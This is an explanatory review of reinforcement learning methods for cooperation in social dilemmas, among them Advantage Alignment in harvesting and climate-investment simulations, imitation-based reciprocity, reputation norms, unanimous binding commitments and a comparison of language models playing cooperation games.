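Agents change from greedy to restrained as β rises, which is good evidence that the shaping term matters. But the scores in the table come from the bush-guarding agents, whose behaviour looks more like private property than reciprocity. An agent that keeps others away from a bush bears the full loss if it overeats there, so restraint is in its own interest. It also zaps any agent that approaches, whether or not that agent has taken too much before. The agents with β = 2 earned the most as a group but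 did poorly in the test because greedy agents could exploit them.

Zapping lets an agent target one player. But the Advantage Alignment formula gives every co-player the same weight, so any ability to single out offenders would have to come from what the agents see. They received only their most recent 15 or 30 images (the paper gives both numbers), so they had little ability to respond to what another agent did much earlier.

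### A simulation of climate investment

Duque and others later applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes the experiments. By default there are five companies and three investors. Each year, investors choose which companies to fund, and each company decides what share u of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk. With investors' money held constant, a company's capital K changes to

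K′ = (1 − u)(1 + g)(1 − XL)K

where g is normal growth, X is the number of climate disasters that year (from 0 to 3) and L is the share of capital that each disaster destroys. The yearly probability of each type of disaster (extreme heat, heavy rain or drought) is

P = P₀ + μt/(1 + λU)

Here P₀ is the starting probability, t is the number of years elapsed, μ sets how fast risk grows, U is the total all companies have spent on mitigation, and λ is how effective that spending is.

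Each company pays for its own mitigation, but the lower risk benefits every company, so mitigation is always worth more to the group than to the company that pays for it. Mitigation benefits nobody when λ is very small, and even a selfish company will pay for it when λ is large enough. The researchers prove that the simulation is a social dilemma for some values of λ just below that threshold, because at those values, mitigation benefits the group but costs the company more than it gains. The proof assumes that investors never move their money, that each investor funds a single company, and that nobody has spent anything on mitigation before.

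At its original settings, InvestESG did not behave like a dilemma. PPO agents reached about the same total wealth even when investors cared almost only about companies' environmental scores. Spending 0.5 per cent of capital on mitigation, which the simulation's designers had labelled cooperative, produced total wealth of about 3,500, while PPO agents reached about 4,000. The researchers therefore multiplied λ by a factor α. They tried values of 1, 50, 70 and 100, and chose 70 because the investors' incentives then made a clear difference.

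A rough calculation supports setting α to 70. In a test with one company and one investor, PPO agents began to spend much more on mitigation at an α of about 30. A single company has nobody to free ride on, so 30 is roughly where mitigation becomes worthwhile for the group. Five equal companies with the same total capital would each receive a fifth of the benefit, so mitigation would become worthwhile for a selfish company only at about 150. At 70, mitigation should therefore benefit the group but not the individual company that pays for it. However, this value also makes each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, whose designers had set λ so that 2.3 trillion dollars a year would limit warming to 1.5°C. The results are therefore more useful for testing the learning method than for guiding climate policy.

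### Higher wealth with less mitigation

With α = 70, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than every version of PPO, including those that rewarded investors for supporting companies with good environmental scores. They reached the same final climate risk while spending the least on mitigation. Capital was also spread more evenly across companies.

The researchers then varied the group size from one company and one investor to ten agents in total, keeping the starting capital the same. Advantage Alignment reached about the same total wealth in every group larger than one company and one investor. PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards fell behind once there were more than two companies and two investors. This result is the best evidence so far that the benefits of a shaping method can last as groups grow. But the comparison did not include selfish PPO agents at each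 group size, so it doesn't show how the advantage over naive learning changed.

It is also unclear what problem the method solved. Free riding should lead selfish companies to spend too little on mitigation, but the PPO companies spent more than the Advantage Alignment companies. The PPO companies spent erratically throughout the simulation, while the Advantage Alignment companies spent mainly when climate risk peaked. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better timing and less waste.

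The researchers explain the gain partly by a bias early in training. Agents measure their advantages against a network's predictions of their returns. While agents are improving, these predictions lag behind, so the measured advantages are positive on average. If an agent's past advantages, which weight the shaping term, average b, the agent learns as if its own advantage were

Aⁱ + βγb × (sum of the co-players' advantages)

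The agent therefore values the other agents' gains regardless of how they have behaved. If βγb equals 1, this part of the update is the same as training on the sum of all agents' rewards. The bias fades as the predictions become more accurate, but the agents may have settled on a cooperative outcome by then.

This is a plausible account of how the method avoids bad equilibria, but the cooperation it describes is unconditional at first. It is also unclear why a partial version of summed rewards works in groups where fully summed rewards fail. The researchers suspect that with a summed reward, agents in larger groups have trouble telling which part of the total they caused. Advantage Alignment predicts each agent's reward separately, which may reduce this problem. The researchers stopped training at 70 million steps because performance fell after that. A fading bias could cause such a decline,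 but so could ordinary training instability.

### Did the agents reciprocate?

The two studies are alike in most of the respects that matter for this question.

| | Commons Harvest | Climate investment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Five copies of one agent | One network for all companies, another for all investors |
| Access to others' rewards | During training, to calculate their advantages | The same |
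| Response to a defector | Zaps anyone who approaches its bush | Not tested |
| One shaper among naive learners | Not tested | Not tested |

When agents share weights, what one learns changes them all, so training cannot easily split them into contributors and free riders. Shared weights also help explain why the companies divided the spending and capital so evenly. Sharing weights cannot explain the whole gain in the climate simulation, because the researchers found that it made PPO agents do worse.

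The companies might have punished a free rider if there had been one, and investors could have done so by withdrawing their money. Programming one company never to mitigate would show whether the other agents punish it. The climate agents have no memory of earlier years, so they could only respond to past behaviour that is visible in the current state of the simulation.

Placing one Advantage Alignment agent among naive learners would test whether it can shape what they learn. When every agent uses the method, the early bias could make the group cooperate without any agent influencing what another learns.

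### Several agents that copy one

Other methods change the group's situation so that each player's behaviour has larger consequences for that player. An early example is the work of Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which combined two types of agent. An innovator learns only from its own reward. An imitator also receives a reward for being as nice to others as the innovator is:

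−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand for each game. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward. Recent actions count for more than older ones, so imitators retaliate but also forgive.

Eccles and colleagues tested groups of five, with one innovator and four imitators, in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game about overharvesting apples. They report that the imitators improved outcomes for the whole group. When they removed the imitators and continued training, the innovator went back to free riding, which is good evidence that reciprocity had sustained its cooperation. Imitators that copied the innovator's general policy, without responding to its behaviour within a game, did not produce cooperation.

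The contribution game suggests why this works. With five players and f = 4/3, a player benefits from contributing if the others' total response reaches 2.86. Four players who all copy that player give a total response of 4. Each imitator also has only one player to respond to, so it doesn't have to answer several players with a single action.

The researchers had to set up this arrangement themselves by choosing who would lead and rewarding everyone else for imitation. The method therefore shows what several reciprocators can achieve, but not that selfish agents would become reciprocators. The imitators don't need to see the innovator's rewards, but the version with a learned measure requires access to the innovator's observations and actions, and all players in the game must have the same actions and payoffs.

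### Reputation

Reputation lets an agent's behaviour towards one partner affect how later partners treat it. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 agents using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. Random pairs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent sees its own and its partner's reputation. A central system then updates both reputations by a fixed rule, or norm.

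Only two of the five norms, "stern judging" and "simple standing", led to cooperation. Under stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. Under simple standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only for defecting against a good partner. A simpler norm, "image scoring", gives a good reputation to anyone who cooperates and a bad one to anyone who defects. It failed, probably because agents who punish a defector lose their own good reputation.

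Even with a suitable norm, cooperation depended on agents that treat good and bad partners differently becoming common enough before defectors took over. Some versions of Q-learning reached this tipping point more easily than others. This may help explain why, in a 2021 experiment described in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Q-learners with public reputations cooperated only if the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra internal reward.

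The norm requires someone to observe every interaction and assign reputations honestly. Geng and colleagues relax part of this assumption. In their model, an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round if the next partner sees the bad reputation and withholds cooperation. If everyone else follows the norm and one act of cooperation restores a good reputation, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2γq is at least 1. For γ = 0.96, q must be at least about 0.52, regardless of population size.

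That calculation depends on agents meeting in pairs. In a contribution game, withholding also punishes players with good reputations, so a norm has to specify whether withholding is justified. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) notes that earlier theory left unclear which norms, apart from image scoring, could support cooperation in games with several players.

### Agreements that take effect only if everyone accepts

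Binding agreements deal with group size more directly. In the method of Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent refuses, everyone acts freely.

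Suppose all players in a contribution game with f = 1.5 propose to contribute. Accepting gives each of them 0.5. If any player refuses, the agreement fails, nobody has a reason to contribute, and everyone gets 0. Each player therefore gains 0.5 from accepting in a group of any size.

The agents learn what to propose by differentiating through the others' decisions to commit. This resembles LOLA, except that LOLA agents anticipate a learning step and these agents anticipate a decision within the current round. A penalty discourages proposals that would leave any player worse off than with no agreement.

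Zhu and colleagues tested this version in groups of two to ten, with five runs for each size. The last two columns are calculated from their results, assuming the pool is divided equally. The paper's formula omits this division, but the results for two and three players closely fit an equal division.

| Players | Agreement rate | Run time (hours) | Total gain | Highest possible gain | Average number of contributors |
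|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 4 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 7 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 12 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 32 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7.3 |

Agreement stayed above 99 per cent, but not everyone contributed. In groups of five, about one player was free riding, and in groups of ten, nearly three were. These numbers are close to the most free riding that contributors should tolerate. In a group of five, four contributors each get back 1.2 for every 1 they contribute, while three would get back only 0.9. In a group of ten, contributors gain only if there are at least seven of them. The players who proposed to contribute nothing appear to have kept most of the surplus from cooperation.

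Unanimity also gives every agent a veto, so a single faulty or stubborn agent could return a group of ten to mutual defection. Zhu and colleagues tested a related problem in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Their agents rejected a deal if the partner proposed to defect, and then defected themselves. This protects an agent from exploitation, but the deal still fails.

The method relies on an environment that can enforce commitments. During training, agents also need each other's rewards to judge whether a proposal would leave anyone worse off. One version of the method estimates the other agents' policies from play, so agents don't need access to them.

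### Four mechanisms for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such mechanisms using six language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played three two-player dilemmas and a three-player public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers tested four changes to these games:

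- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players see a record of their new partner's recent moves. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator act for them, according to a public plan that depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

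For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. The scores below are averages over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulated selection process in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
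|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium under each. The differences in results therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. Reputation did worst, and it was less effective when the models had more information. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Chiva Gil's agents saw a label, good or bad, that already expressed a norm, whereas the language models had to judge raw histories themselves. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing reputation systems with explicit norms.

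The averages come mostly from two-player games. In the three-player public goods game, 94 per cent of the models' proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did. Letting the mediator act was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of mediator proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trust, but the rate was about 22 per cent lower in the public goods game. When the public goods game was repeated, GPT-5.2 and the two weakest models often defected in the first round.

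The models did not learn during these experiments, so the results show how they respond to incentives rather than whether they can shape each other. Contracts need a way to enforce payments, and mediation needs a third party that everyone trusts to follow its plan. Repetition needs neither, but players must keep meeting the same partners. It led to nearly full cooperation once selection had removed the models that used it badly.
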